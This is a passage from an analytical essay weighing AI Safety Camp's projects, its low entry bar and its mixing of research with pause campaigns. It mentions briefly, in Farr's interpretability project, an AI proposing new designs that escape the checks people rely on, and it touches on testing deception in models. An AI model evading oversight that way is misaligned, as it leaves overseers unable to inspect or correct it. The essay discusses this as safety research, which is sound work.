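Ellen told donors that an AISC8 project called "Policy Proposals for High-Risk AI" had received $594,000 in grants, including $200,000 from Open Philanthropy, then the largest funder in AI safety, and $184,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. This was probably the project that became the Lab, since the edition and subject match. If so, the Lab accounts for over 40% of all the grant money the organisers reported for camp projects.

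The idea was conventional, but few people in AI safety were working on it. The AI Act needs good standards to work, and writing them means years of committee meetings. Gil thinks the camp suits such work because volunteers can get first results on something that funders wouldn't yet support.

Gil is a reliable source on Gil's own career. The claim about the standards is harder to accept on Gil's word, because it praises the Lab's own work and Gil made it in support of a fundraiser. A member of the standards committee from outside the Lab could say much more about who improved which clause. The grants are independent evidence that funders thought the work worth continuing, but not that it changed the standards.

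### AI that gives wise advice

Chris Leong's AISC10 project started from the worry that AI will make people more powerful without making them wiser. While most alignment research tries to get an AI to do what people want, Leong wanted AI advisers that would help people want sensible things, or at least notice when a decision could go badly wrong. For example, if a minister were deciding whether to let the military use a new AI system, an ordinary assistant might give a correct summary, while a wise adviser would also ask what the minister had failed to consider.

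The project's original title specified imitation learning, in which a model learns to copy examples of the desired behaviour. One problem is that someone has to decide whose behaviour is wise. Another is that a model could pick up a wise person's tone without their judgement.

Leong changed direction during the camp. In a comment under Ellen's fundraiser, Leong described realising that the subject should be wise advisers trained by any method, and that building up a new area of research would be more useful than trying to make all the progress alone. The four-person team ended up arguing that AI wisdom deserves research and proposing next steps, but didn't report building or testing an adviser.

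Leong credits the camp with the new direction, useful reading that teammates found, and weekly meetings that made it harder to put work off. A stipend also eased money worries. The Cambridge ERA:AI program later accepted Leong as a fellow. Leong thinks leading the project may have helped, but says there is no way of knowing how much.

Treating wise AI advice as a separate part of AI safety was at least uncommon, though concern about foolish decisions is not new. The project is no more than a promising start until there is evidence that its advice leads to better decisions. A survey of users wouldn't be enough, since people often like advice that flatters them.

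### Three projects from one group

Groundless, a research group, ran Autostructures, AI 2037 and a project on what its lead, Matt Farr, calls substrate-flexible risk at AISC11. In all three, the group questions whether the field's usual ways of describing AI will still work as the technology changes. The organisers don't appear to have published results from AISC11, so only Autostructures has a reported outcome, which dates from the year before.

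Autostructures is about how people do research with AI. Researchers normally write down a fixed model, such as a set of equations, and everyone who uses it works with the same one. The Autostructures team wants AI to produce a model on demand from informal notes and adapt it to whoever is using it. At AISC10, sixteen people worked on this, including two co-leads and two facilitators. They first designed interfaces and then split into four groups:

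- The first explored how AI could extract formal ideas from conversations.
- The second looked at combining models from different fields.
- The third developed tools for changing a formal model in a way that takes account of its context.
- The fourth worked towards a wiki that would explain the same research differently to each reader.

This is the most original of the cases here and one of the hardest to judge. The team gave presentations and continued the work, but its published account includes no test of whether researchers understood more or made fewer mistakes with these tools. Keeping models fixed also has an advantage, because two people who use the same equations can find the exact line they disagree about. If an AI gives each of them a tailored version, it may hide the disagreement. Landry and Ellen's argument about control became easier to check when their team began to put it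 into ordinary mathematics, and Autostructures would have to keep that benefit.

The camp clearly supplied people for the project. Kuil Schoneveld, who was on the AISC10 team, led the AISC11 version. This shows that the camp kept a line of work going, but not that the work was useful.

Farr's project concerns interpretability, where most current tools suit a particular kind of neural network. Farr worries that a more capable AI could propose new designs that those tools don't work on, and so escape the checks people had relied on. A company might accept such a design simply because it runs faster, without noticing that the tools no longer work. Farr uses "substrate" to mean roughly the form in which a computation takes place, whereas Ellen uses it to mean the physical material of the machines.

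Researchers already know that a tool made for one architecture may fail on another. Farr adds that the AI itself might cause the change in architecture. He reports in the project summary on AI Safety Camp's AISC11 page that the interpretability researcher Leonard Bereska said he hadn't thought of this. Bereska's comment is a little evidence from an outsider that the idea is new, although it is Farr who reports it. A 2025 AI safety conference in Tokyo had accepted an earlier version of Farr's position paper, so the basic idea didn't originate at AISC11. The new team was supposed to make the argument more rigorous and plan how to test it.

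AI 2037 also needed more definite predictions, because its claim that AI lacks "integrity" is hard to test. Groundless Alignment planned to have participants write specific bets and forecasts and collect evidence on both sides. A useful bet would specify a task, a date and an error rate.

### Projects with little to show

Successes are easier to find than failures. The organisers' track record lists teams that wrote papers or won grants, and grateful alumni post comments when the camp is raising money. If a team falls apart partway through, the original proposal is usually the only record of it.

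The proposed AISC10 white paper on pausing large training runs had no lead in October 2024, but the project seems to have gone ahead. AI Safety Camp's results include a seven-person project, "Building the Pause Button", which studied the supply chains of AI training to find places to intervene. Joep Meindertsma, the founder of PauseAI, is named first among its members and so was presumably its lead.

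One AISC10 team reported a thin result. Claire Short and four others wanted to connect human brain activity with what happens inside a language model, hoping that people could one day steer AI with brain signals. They compared electrical recordings from people's brains with the internal activity of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, during language tasks. They used a method that tests whether two systems treat the same things as similar. For example, if the brain responds in much the same way to "dog" and "wolf" but differently to "invoice", the method can test whether the model does too.

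They found small correlations and said that more experiments were needed to confirm them. Even a confirmed correlation might not reflect a deeper resemblance between the brain and the model, since long or rare words could affect both. Steering a model would require far more than a weak correlation, because the signals would have to reliably show what a person wants.

The team gave no specific reason for getting no further, but a lack of time was probably part of it. Five people working ten hours a week for three months put in about 650 hours in total, or roughly four months of full-time work by one person. In that time they had to learn each other's fields, prepare the data and try several methods.

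Masaharu Mizumoto's project at the same edition produced more, but fell well short of the "Ideally Virtuous AI System" in its title. His team thinks AI should have a good character instead of following moral rules. They surveyed people about moral dilemmas, generated more than 1,000 new ones and found that people largely agreed about which choices were virtuous. They also claimed to have shown, in a three-month project, that virtue ethics is better than its two main rivals, a question philosophers have long debated.

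The dataset could be useful whether or not that claim is right. But agreement about what a virtuous person would do doesn't show that a model trained on the answers would behave virtuously when it had something to gain from behaving badly. The team planned to train a first prototype and publish at least three papers, but the prototype wasn't ready when the camp released its results in September 2025.

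## Does a low bar for projects do more good than harm?

For research projects, a low bar probably does more good than harm, mainly because newcomers learn from taking part. The chance of finding ideas that stricter programs would refuse is a smaller benefit. Serious harm from even a few of the extra projects could outweigh both.

### The case for openness

The organisers' case comes down to four premises:

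1. Nobody knows which agenda is right. (An agenda is a line of work that rests on a shared view of what makes AI dangerous and what would help.)
2. Experts disagree about which projects are good.
3. Selective programs miss people and ideas.
4. A failed project costs little, and the people on it still learn something.

Linsefors came to the first premise through experience. In the discussion of *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*, she wrote that she had started more research projects than she finished and had changed her mind many times, which left her unsure which view of AI risk is correct. The premise is hard to deny, since serious researchers' views range from alignment being manageable to its being impossible. But people who are unsure which view is correct can still judge some projects more promising than others, and rule some out. A project can also fail by the standards of its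 own agenda, for example if it measures deception in language models with a test that the models could pass by guessing. So uncertainty about agendas is a good reason to be lenient about a project's assumptions, but not about its methods.

#### Do experts disagree?

Linsefors told Ellen's donors that she expected "high disagreement" about which projects are good and which are useless, but she gave no measurements. Peter Barnett, an AI safety researcher who took part in the camp in 2021, thought all the projects in Linsefors's part of AISC9 were good or fine, while Thomas Kwa, an alignment researcher, doubted the camp's current quality. Both were worried by Landry and Ellen's work on the limits of control. Kwa was 90% sure that Landry's writing was crankery, but the Survival and Flourishing Fund had given the project $305,000. Only one other project on Ellen's list of grants received more.

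What this implies depends on why experts disagree. If they disagree because they read the proposals in a hurry, averaging their scores can cancel out many of the errors. But if they hold different beliefs about AI, averaging favours projects that nobody dislikes. A project that two reviewers score at 10 and three at 2 averages 5.2, so it would lose to one that all five score at 6, even if the two enthusiasts are right about how AI works. The camp's rule that one sympathetic organiser is enough makes sense when beliefs differ, but it works poorly when reviewers are rushed, because one hurried reader makes more mistakes than a panel of five.

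#### What do selective programs miss?

Linsefors argued that anyone who thinks programs like MATS are the only ones worth running has to believe both that only the top talent matters and that these programs never reject anyone worth accepting. She called the second belief "kind of insane". She is right that no selection is perfect, but a critic could agree and still think that the people MATS misses would achieve too little to justify the effort of finding them, or that a larger MATS would find them more reliably.

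She also noted that some participants go on to MATS after the camp. The camp may have found talent that MATS hadn't yet recognised, but people also apply to several programs and get into the harder ones once they know more. Her better evidence is about people who never apply to a selective program. Some can't leave a job for three months of full-time work. Others underestimate themselves. One alumnus in *Theory of Change for AI Safety Camp* doubted being smart enough for AI safety research, decided to try AISC6 before giving up, and now does such research full-time.

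Barnett suggested that even someone who is 80% sure that only top talent matters, and sees a 20% chance that a wider net helps, should probably still want the camp to exist because it is so cheap. Leaving aside any harm, that 20% chance justifies the camp's cost if the benefit would be more than five times the cost when a wider net does help.

The premise is weaker for ideas than for people. Heitzig already had the idea of agents that aim for a range when he came to the camp with it, and Farr's worry about new AI designs had already been presented at a conference. The camp gave them teammates. But stricter programs may discourage people from developing ideas like theirs. Linsefors blames short grants for pushing researchers towards work that produces visible results quickly, and a three-month program that requires only a plausible plan puts less of that pressure on them.

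#### Is failure cheap?

A failed project costs the camp little money. Linsefors put the camp's cost at $600 to $3,000 per participant and guessed that MATS costs about $50,000 per participant, including the stipend. On those figures, a place at MATS costs 17 to 83 times as much as one at the camp. Marius Hobbhahn, who took part in the 2021–22 camp and later co-founded Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, estimated that it costs about 50 times as much. He thought the camp had less impact than MATS, but clearly enough to justify its cost.

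These figures leave out most of what the volunteers contribute. Someone who works ten hours a week for 14 weeks gives the camp 140 hours. At an assumed wage of $25 an hour, that time is worth $3,500, which is more than the camp spends on them. Including it raises the cost per person to between $4,100 and $6,500, so a place at MATS costs only about 8 to 12 times as much.

Whether those hours are a real loss depends on what the volunteers would have done otherwise, a question John Salter raised in the discussion of Ellen's *We don't want to post again* (2025). Linsefors thinks many people would have been left to themselves, and that even a sub-optimal project builds their skills faster than being on their own. This is plausible for someone who would have read papers alone in the evenings, but less so for someone who could have joined a stronger team. One participant told the organisers that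 they regretted joining because they could have learned more doing other things.

### What an extra success costs

A simple calculation shows how much depends on who chooses the projects. Its numbers are made up, except for the hours. A team of five working 10 hours a week for 14 weeks, the length of AISC11, spends 5 × 10 × 14 = 700 hours on a project. Suppose 30 proposals arrive and two of them would turn out to be valuable.

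- A panel ranks the proposals and takes ten. It recognises each valuable one with a probability of 0.5, so on average it gets 2 × 0.5 = 1 success.
- A program with a minimum standard takes 20. Each valuable proposal passes with a probability of 0.85, so on average the program gets 2 × 0.85 = 1.7 successes.

The minimum standard brings an extra 0.7 successes, and the ten extra projects take 7,000 hours. Each extra success therefore takes 7,000 ÷ 0.7 = 10,000 hours, or between five and six years of full-time work by one person. That is only about 40% more than the 7,000 hours the panel needs for its one success. In money, the extra successes look cheap. Ten more projects would have added $30,000 to Ellen's budget for AISC11, without stipends for participants, or about $43,000 per extra success.

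The minimum standard also has only about a 2% chance of missing both valuable projects (0.15 × 0.15), compared with 25% for the panel (0.5 × 0.5), if mistakes about the two projects are independent. That difference is important to anyone who thinks a single project could matter enormously.

The answer changes quickly if the panel is better or worse at recognising valuable projects:

| Chance that the panel recognises a valuable project | Panel's successes | Extra successes from the minimum standard | Hours per extra success |
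|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.9 | About 7,800 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 10,000 |
| 0.7 | 1.4 | 0.3 | About 23,300 |
| 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.1 | 70,000 |

If experts can usually spot the good projects, a low bar is a waste of time as a way of finding them. If experts do only a little better than chance, a low bar is a reasonable bet. (Someone who picked ten of the 30 at random would have a one in three chance of including any given project.)

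Much of the advantage also comes from size rather than ranking. If the panel had 20 places and filled the last ten at random from the proposals it had passed over, it would pick up half of the successes it had missed, on average, for a total of 1.5. So a selective program could get most of the benefit by growing, if it could find the staff and mentors. The camp can grow more easily because its leads run their own teams.

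#### If the extra projects teach skills

Ten extra teams of five would give 50 more people a place. According to Linsefors, Arb Research, which the camp commissioned to assess its impact, based its calculation on 5–10% of participants becoming AI safety researchers. At that rate, the extra teams would produce between 2.5 and 5 new researchers, with 1,400 to 2,800 hours needed for each. If half of them would have become researchers anyway, the hours per extra researcher double to between 2,800 and 5,600. That is still well below the 10,000 hours needed for an extra successful project, and the program would get both from the same hours.

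This is the best argument for the low bar, but it relies on a rate for all participants, and people on the weakest projects may learn less than average. It also comes from an assessment that the camp paid for. Ellen said the main evaluator had no connection with the camp, but still advised people to treat the report with some skepticism.

#### If some of them do harm

Suppose instead that one in 20 of the extra projects does as much harm as a valuable project does good. The harm from ten extra projects would then cancel out half a success on average, shrinking the gain from 0.7 successes to 0.2, and each extra success would take 35,000 hours. If 7% of the extra projects were this harmful, the gain would disappear.

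The limit is much lower if a bad project can do more damage than a good one can do good. If it does ten times as much, one harmful project in about 140 would wipe out the gain. A useful new way to make AI more capable might be that bad, since nobody can take it back after publication. So the camp can safely be lenient about whether a project will be useful only if it is strict about whether the project could be harmful. Linsefors says the camp is strict about possible harm.

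### Habryka's assessment

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, is probably the camp's most influential critic. He assessed it for the Long-Term Future Fund, which has paid for much AI safety work and had given the camp $85,000 in 2021. In a comment that someone copied into the discussion of *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*, he said he had mostly evaluated the individual leads and their teams, for what he thought was the 2023 edition, and was unexcited about almost all of them. He considered funding only the teams he liked, but they were a small fraction of the total, and he recommended against a grant. The leads seemed markedly worse to him than in earlier years, so he didn't want to rely on the earlier camps' results.

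Linsefors replied that Habryka's view is one person's opinion, and that people in AI safety often feel unexcited about most of what the others are doing. She added that he changed his mind at the same time as funding for the field dropped sharply, after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. She guessed that the camp's new structure had led him to pay more attention to the projects, and argued that the camp's openness explains both the few projects he liked and the many he didn't.

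Her last answer is the best one. Any reviewer should find most projects in a program with a low bar unexciting. In the fictional program with 20 places, more than 18 projects achieve little on average, yet the program still gets more successes than the panel. But Habryka's assessment raises the question of whether the program needed those projects. If he could tell in advance which teams were promising, a funder could pay for those and leave out the rest.

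The 2023 edition, AISC8, offers a partial test of this. It produced AI Standards Lab, probably the best-funded project on Ellen's list. If Habryka liked that team, he was a good judge and a grant for his favourites would have been enough, but if he didn't, he would have missed the year's most successful project, at least by funding. In his comment, he doesn't say which teams he liked.

Some donors gave his opinion weight without checking it, which can make one assessment look like several. Austin Chen asked whether other donors were holding back because quality had dropped, "as Oli claims", and said he was mostly deferring to what he had read online. Gergő Gáspár, who founded effective altruism and AI safety groups in Hungary and took part in the camp, wrote in *Why AI Safety Camp struggles with fundraising* that people don't donate because others aren't donating, and that nobody really knows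 why.

At least one large funder seems to have reached a different conclusion. Longterm Wiki's *General support of AI Safety Camp* lists a $200,000 grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round, including $110,000 in matching money. The two judgements were made two years apart, so the camp may have improved in between, or the fund may have valued much the same camp more highly.

### Too few papers

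In January 2024, Kwa tried to judge the camp by its publications. Only two papers on a list the organisers had shown to donors dated from 2022 or later. One was in what he called a second-tier journal and the other in a workshop at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. He counted 52 participants in the latest completed edition and thought the rate of publication was poor.

Bushnaq replied that the list had only eight papers in total, so the rate hadn't dropped much. That means six papers in the four years from 2018 to 2021 and two in the next two years, or 1.5 a year and then one a year. If papers kept appearing at random at the earlier rate, there would still be a 42% chance of seeing two or fewer in two years. So the count is very weak evidence that the camp had got worse. It is better evidence that the camp never produced many papers, which is a fair point against anyone who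 defends it by its research. (Papers also take time. The one from Heitzig's AISC9 project came out seven months after Kwa's comment.)

Ellen answered that the organisers hadn't tried to get papers into selective venues. Much of the safety research that people now value first appeared outside peer-reviewed journals, and he pointed to about 50 research outputs from past camps, including forum posts. He accepted papers as a sanity check, and said he would worry if papers, grants and jobs had all declined relative to earlier editions. Kwa replied that peer review is a basic check that work is new, clear and of some minimum quality. He has a good point, because anyone can post on a forum, and a count of 50 outputs doesn't measure their quality.

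Kwa did assess one of them, a camp team's post on soft optimisation (agents pursuing a goal without pushing it to extremes). He found it a bit lower in quality and volume than a post of his own that had taken nine person-weeks and that he considered not quite good enough to publish. He estimated that the camp team's post had taken 24 person-weeks. A member of the team thought 12 to 15 was more accurate, and said that they had been beginners who were learning the subject for much of that time. Even on the member's figures, the team took a third to two-thirds more time than Kwa to produce a slightly weaker post, which is a poor way to produce research but a respectable result for beginners.

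Kwa's deeper argument was that a few people and projects produce most of the value in research, so the camp shouldn't use the number of new researchers as its main measure. The camp's grants fit this pattern. Eleven projects on Ellen's list received about $1.4 million, and three of them received 83% of it. Kwa proposed adding up the research that recent alumni go on to produce, but didn't have time to do it. Linsefors thought this wasn't a bad idea, and mentioned Hobbhahn, an alumnus with many publications that aren't on the camp's list. A few outstanding alumni could justify the whole program, but only if it made a difference to them, and Linsefors admitted that she didn't know how far the most successful alumni would have got without the camp.

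### Should newcomers decide for themselves?

Leong, who wanted stricter filtering for the sake of newcomers, also argued that researchers with a sense of what has impact are much more valuable than those without one. Linsefors usually answers worries about wasted time by saying that the participants are adults, who decide for themselves after the camp explains what each project involves.

Linsefors treats the camp's own rules in much the same way. She wrote that at one time of year, someone emails her once or twice a week to ask whether they can break some rule. She tells them they can't, explains a loophole that has the same effect, and warns them that using it is probably a bad idea. She likes that this makes them responsible for the choice, and she doesn't know enough about their lives to be sure they are making a mistake.

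Respect for adults' choices is a good reason not to forbid a project, but newcomers don't yet have much of the information they need to choose well. Barnett worried that they might not know how fringe some of the views behind the AISC9 Stop/Pause projects were in the AI safety community. Applicants read the lead's own description, which the organisers have helped to improve, so a weak idea may look better than it did in the first draft. The camp could address this without refusing anyone by publishing the organiser's main doubts next to each project.

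Linsefors's other answer is that the camp mainly builds skills. She ranks learning by doing first among its benefits, finding collaborators second, and the projects' direct results third. *Thoughts on AI Safety Camp*, an evaluation by an independent alignment researcher, describes a similar role that such a program could play, which is to offer projects like those in a university class. Students can learn a lot from class projects even if nobody reads the results.

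This answer doesn't fit well with the hope of finding neglected ideas. If skill is the main product, an established problem might teach more than an unorthodox one, because someone could tell the team when it had gone wrong. Gáspár suggested that some teams could work through a tested curriculum, such as the one published online by ARENA, a technical AI safety course that is hard to get into. Linsefors thinks people have to attempt something real, because some of the know-how comes only from trying. She also thinks a mentor speeds up the learning but isn't essential, since otherwise the field could never have started. Some people can clearly learn this way, but the founders of a field are an unusual group, and it doesn't follow that most beginners will learn much from a project with a weak plan.

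Alumni say they did learn, but the most impressive examples come from AISC6, the only edition that relied on mentors, held before leads could propose their own projects. Bushnaq says he might never have worked in AI safety without AISC6, and that four of the six people on his interpretability team at Apollo Research had been to one of the camps. Hobbhahn also took part in AISC6. Later supporters have experience more relevant to the present format. One of them, Gil from AISC8, thinks the bar is not too low and says the projects vary in promise but give people a chance to start doing useful work straight away. However, people who regret taking part are less likely to write a comment for a fundraiser.

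### The weakest project on the list

Gáspár thinks the camp has an excellent track record but that its bar for leads is probably too low. He quoted a colleague's remark about programs that want high-profile leads: "you are only as strong as your weakest project". The worry is that a good researcher who sees a poor project on the list will recruit elsewhere, which lowers the average and gives the next good researcher more reason to stay away. Gáspár said he hadn't studied the projects himself and was relying on knowledgeable people who had told him it was a problem.

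Linsefors replied that the camp exists to start worthwhile projects that would otherwise not have happened, not to attract high-profile leads, who can find collaborators through SPAR or MATS. Ellen likes the unglamorous name "AI Safety Camp" because it keeps away people who mainly want admiration or influence.

That is a good answer for leads, but a poor reputation for the camp could still hurt participants. An employer who sees the camp on a CV may not know whether the project was careful or muddled, and may assume it was muddled. The weaker projects would then hurt the job prospects of people on the better ones. Those people can protect themselves by showing the employer their work, which is easier if they have a paper or a working tool than if they mostly spent the project learning.

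Chris, a commenter replying to Gáspár, defended hosting "wild and ambitious projects" as the core of what the camp offers, but also wanted a good number of solid, less speculative ones. Chris thought the solid projects would keep the camp from pulling the field too far towards wild ideas, and make newcomers less likely to have a bad first experience and give up on AI safety. The camp's list already has roughly this mix, since most of its research is close to the mainstream.

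### Should Ellen's judgement count against the camp?

Some people also object to Ellen's part in running the camp, mainly because of his arguments about the limits of control. Kwa worried that Ellen can't tell crankery from good research, but granted that Ellen may have contributed a great deal to the camp's past success.

In January 2025, Habryka said that Ellen was his main reason for not supporting the camp, and that he might otherwise have covered its funding gap himself. He called wanting to stop AI pretty reasonable, and objected instead to arguments he found incomprehensible and to the confidence with which Ellen made claims he thought were wrong. He also said he had heard at least three or four conversations in which people who were considering the camp, or discussing others who were, had serious hesitations because of Ellen. He would himself advise people not to take part for this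 reason.

Bushnaq, who thought he was fairly close to the camps, hadn't heard anything of the kind. He asked for details, which he said might change his decision to donate. But the recent camps still seemed obviously good to him. He had found AISC6 fantastic and didn't think Ellen had become any worse since then. He later gave $5,500. His support carries some weight because he had argued with Ellen at length about the control of AGI and still thought Ellen was wrong.

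Both men were reporting what they had heard from people they know, and people with doubts about Ellen are more likely to share them with Habryka. Applications rose by 65% for AISC10, so Ellen's reputation doesn't put off most people. It could still put off some of the strongest candidates, who have other programs to choose from, and the total wouldn't show it.

Linsefors doubted that Ellen's views could have affected project quality, because Ellen had not accepted any project she would have rejected and the organisers are only lightly involved once a project starts. Her view is useful evidence because she disagrees with him about alignment. But she had a low bar herself, so it shows only that his choices met a permissive standard. She has also stopped organising, and her remark doesn't cover the newer projects in Ellen's stream, which has since doubled in size by the organisers' count.

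Ellen's judgement about AGI matters most where the camp relies on it. If he were evaluating research on the limits of control, a critic would have good reason to worry that he would be too generous. Kralisch decides on most technical research, so that worry has little force there. For campaigns, Ellen mainly needs to judge whether a plan is careful and whether the team can carry it out, and there is some evidence that he does this well. He was unsure about Williams's AISC9 project on messages to Congress. After several calls, he let it go ahead on condition that Williams recruited people with expertise in policy communication, which Williams did.

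One commenter asked why Ellen should matter to donors when the camp has a strong track record. Habryka answered that the record belongs to earlier editions, and that donors should judge the camp as it is now. That is fair, since the format and most of the organisers have changed. But Ellen helped organise every edition up to AISC10 except the second, so the older successes do show that good work is possible at a camp he helps to run, even if they can't show that the new format works.

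Replacing Ellen might also be difficult. Linsefors estimated that without someone committed to it for the long term, the camp would have about a 50% chance of closing each year, which gives it a one in eight chance of lasting three years. Ellen has been that person, and Linsefors has said there would be no camp without him. Habryka's best guess was that closing the camp would be slightly good, and he hoped someone else would start something similar. Bushnaq preferred to keep the camp rather than hope for a better replacement. His position seems more sensible while the camp costs so little, because people can start a better one without waiting for it to close.

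## Should one program train researchers and run campaigns?

One program can train researchers and run campaigns if outsiders can tell the research from the campaigns and the campaigns keep their volunteers out of serious trouble. AI Safety Camp does fairly well on the first condition. The second was in doubt for at least one project, which sought organisers for Stop AI, a group whose protests have led to several arrests.

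### What careless campaigning could cost

AI safety researcher Peter Barnett thought the camp was probably good on balance, but in January 2024 he worried that its Stop/Pause projects could make people in AI safety seem "crazy, uninformed, or careless". He counted three of the four Stop/Pause projects at AISC9 as communication, politics or advocacy. Much of the damage would fall on people who had nothing to do with the campaign. If a volunteer tells a senator's assistant that a chatbot will soon kill everyone, the next visitor from a safety institute may have to spend much of the meeting addressing that claim.

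Ellen answered that each project had a careful scope. One was engineering, the legal team relied on existing law, and the team working on messages to Congress would only assess such campaigns, not run them. This addresses much of the worry about AISC9, but less of the worry about AISC10, whose list included a plan to show ads to a million people a week. Barnett accepted that Ellen would probably be more careful in future, but was still fairly worried about poorly done advocacy. Part of his worry came from Ellen's own forum posts, which Ellen agreed he should have spent far more time checking.

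The Stop AI proposal for AISC11 supports Barnett's other worry, that newcomers wouldn't know how contested some views are. It told applicants that "research shows why controlling ASI sufficiently to stay safe would fall outside theoretical limits". A law student would reasonably assume from this that researchers had settled the matter, but nobody has published a proof. The camp tells applicants that its projects start from very different assumptions, but that doesn't help much when a project presents a disputed claim as a finding. Replacing "research shows" with "Landry and Ellen argue" would have fixed this.

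When the donor Austin Chen objected to the polarisation, Ellen asked him whether it came from the idea of a pause or from how people campaign for one. Some of it must come from the idea, since a pause costs companies and their investors a lot of money. But the choice of demand also matters. In July 2026, hundreds of people marched from OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco to the offices of Anthropic and Google DeepMind (Hunter, 2026, *Photos*). The writer Robin Sloan, who joined them, explains in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* (2026) that he would have stayed away from a march against AI in general. He came because this one made such a precise demand, that the head of every major AI company publicly commit to pausing frontier development if every other major lab credibly does the same. A company head can agree to that without falling behind competitors.

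Linsefors told Ellen's donors that not trying to slow AI down isn't an option "if we want to survive". If she is right, somebody should campaign, but it need not be a training program for researchers, because PauseAI already recruits and trains volunteers. *Reflections on PauseCon 2026* is a participant's account of a PauseAI event with lobbying training, meetings and a protest. The participant came away more supportive of the group's approach. The camp makes a narrower contribution by giving someone with an untested idea for a campaign a small team and a deadline.

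### Does a campaign bias the research next to it?

A researcher should be willing to conclude that a pause would fail. Ellen accepts projects into his stream if they help to pause or stop AI, so a research team there knows from the start which conclusion would be welcome.

Combining research and campaigning can distort results even if nobody cheats. Suppose a team runs 100 analyses, and the correct result would help the campaign in 50 of them and hurt it in the other 50. In each group, five analyses contain a mistake that reverses the result. The team rechecks every unwelcome result, as people tend to, and accepts the welcome ones. It will find the five mistakes that hurt the campaign and miss the five that help it, ending up with 55 helpful results and 45 unhelpful ones.

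At the camp, this danger is mostly confined to Ellen's stream, since Kralisch handles most of the research. One example is Will Petillo's model of the way to a treaty, because the team has to decide which feedback loops to include. The team could reduce the danger by promising to publish the model even if it makes a treaty look hopeless.

#### Safety-washing

Ellen replies that research done for AI companies isn't neutral either. In *Some reasons to start a project to stop harmful AI*, he writes that companies use researchers to give the public an impression of safety instead of actual safety. This is safety-washing, and it can happen without anyone lying. For example, a safety team might test a new model for the dangers it knows how to test for. The model passes, and the company publishes the results. Customers and officials conclude that the model is safe, although the tests covered only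 some of the dangers. Sales of the model then help pay for a more powerful one.

Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI's separate American organisation, made a similar complaint around the start of 2024 in *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy*, an interview on The Inside View podcast. She said AI companies had hired people who cared about the danger and "gotten them on team OpenAI". Safety work, she said, had come to mean building a more capable system and then testing it, so nobody could know whether a system was safe until someone had built it. She asked listeners to imagine climate activists and oil executives dating each other and going to the same parties.

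Whether a piece of research is safety-washing depends on what the company would have done without it. If the company would have delayed releasing a model, a reassuring but incomplete test did harm. If it would have released the model anyway, the test may at least have revealed a problem that someone could fix. People outside a company can rarely tell which. So Ellen and Elmore have a good reason to distrust reassuring results from company researchers, but they haven't shown that the research does more harm than good. An alarming study from a campaign also doesn't correct the bias in a flattering one from a company, so an official who receives both has to check both.

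The camp's organisers have taken a side on this question. Ellen's fundraiser for AISC11 lists jobs that alumni went on to take, including one at OpenAI. In a note below the list, the organisers say they consider positions at OpenAI "net negative" and are seriously concerned about positions at the other companies trying to build AGI. The list also includes two jobs at PauseAI and a founder of Stop AI, with no such warning. The organisers are entitled to this view, and they deserve credit for telling donors about it. But someone who hopes to join a company's safety team should hear it before signing up for the camp.

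### Studying a campaign before running it

Barnett said he would be more comfortable with the Stop/Pause projects if they concentrated on understanding what they were advocating. For example, he would have preferred a report on how lawyers and programmers could stop AI companies from using people's data, rather than an attempt to start a coalition to do so.

Barnett's proposal fits Finn's AISC11 coalition project. A team following it would start with ten groups of artists, ten of teachers and ten of religious leaders, instead of writing to hundreds of people and groups. It would ask what each group wants from AI companies and what it would refuse to sign. If eight of the ten artists' groups wanted payment for their work and only two would support a pause, the team would know that the groups were not united behind a pause. It could then look for another demand before writing to everyone else.

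At two hours per group, including notes, the interviews would take 60 hours, less than a tenth of the 700 hours that five volunteers put in over an edition. The team should also decide in advance what result would make it stop, because otherwise it will probably find a reason to carry on. One such result would be that fewer than half the groups of any kind accept the same demand.

Some campaigns have deadlines. The AISC9 team that worked on data disclosure submitted its design to a European consultation in summer 2024, and a careful study of whether consultations work might not have appeared until after this one closed. Barnett's rule is most useful when the campaign is easy to postpone and a failure would be hard to undo.

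Ananthi Al Ramiah's AISC11 project, which planned to test messages about AI in survey experiments, already does what Barnett asked for. But a study can mislead campaigners too. Suppose the team tests ten messages that have no effect, and counts a message as successful if chance alone would produce such a result only one time in 20. The probability that at least one message appears to work is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. An advocacy group might then spend its budget on a useless slogan. If the team retests the best message on new people, the probability that a message appears to work both times is about 2%.

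The project could also find a reason not to campaign. If every message that increased support for regulation also made the speaker less credible, the project might advise leaving the subject to others.

### Could a mass movement backfire?

Al Ramiah had taken that possibility from Anton Leicht. Each of Leicht's three warnings describes a way a mass movement could do more harm than no movement.

- If it looks like a fake grassroots campaign, lawmakers may ignore genuine letters as well.
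- If powerful funders or politicians capture it, they can redirect it to their own purposes.
- If its demands are incoherent, a company can grant the cheapest one, such as a small fund for artists, and claim to have listened.

The first two dangers come from depending on a few sources of money. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that PauseAI's largest single funder is the Future of Life Institute, the non-profit whose 2023 open letter inspired the group's name. Opponents can use this against PauseAI however sincere its volunteers are. But Elmore told The Inside View that her first protest, outside a Meta building, drew 25 people, and such a small turnout is presumably evidence against a fake mass movement paid for by funders. The camp has the same problem on a smaller scale, since its $15,000 in donations for Stop/Pause projects came from two people. There is no sign that they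 influenced the choice of projects, but a stream with so few donors can't easily risk annoying one of them.

The demand at the July march shows that a protest can be coherent. The demands at a nationwide protest in October were broader. KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026) reports that protesters called for a freeze on rapid AI development and for more thoughtful regulation from Congress. The two demands are compatible, but Congress could pass some rules without a freeze and say it had acted.

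Elmore argues well against waiting for a "warning shot", an accident bad enough to show the danger without being the final disaster. Several organisations expected the public to rise up by itself after one. She replied that lasting movements rarely start that way, because someone has to have built a network beforehand, and that there may be no warning shot at all. If she is right, waiting may produce an angrier movement with less experienced leaders. That doesn't make the dangers Leicht describes any smaller, but it is a reason to deal with them while the movement is still small.

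Stop AI has suffered from a few people it couldn't control, which can happen even to a movement with honest funding and a clear demand.

### The hard case: Stop AI

Elmore told Goldman, a reporter at *Fortune*, that she kicked Stop AI's founders, Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, out of PauseAI because they wanted protests that would break the law.

#### Blockades and court cases

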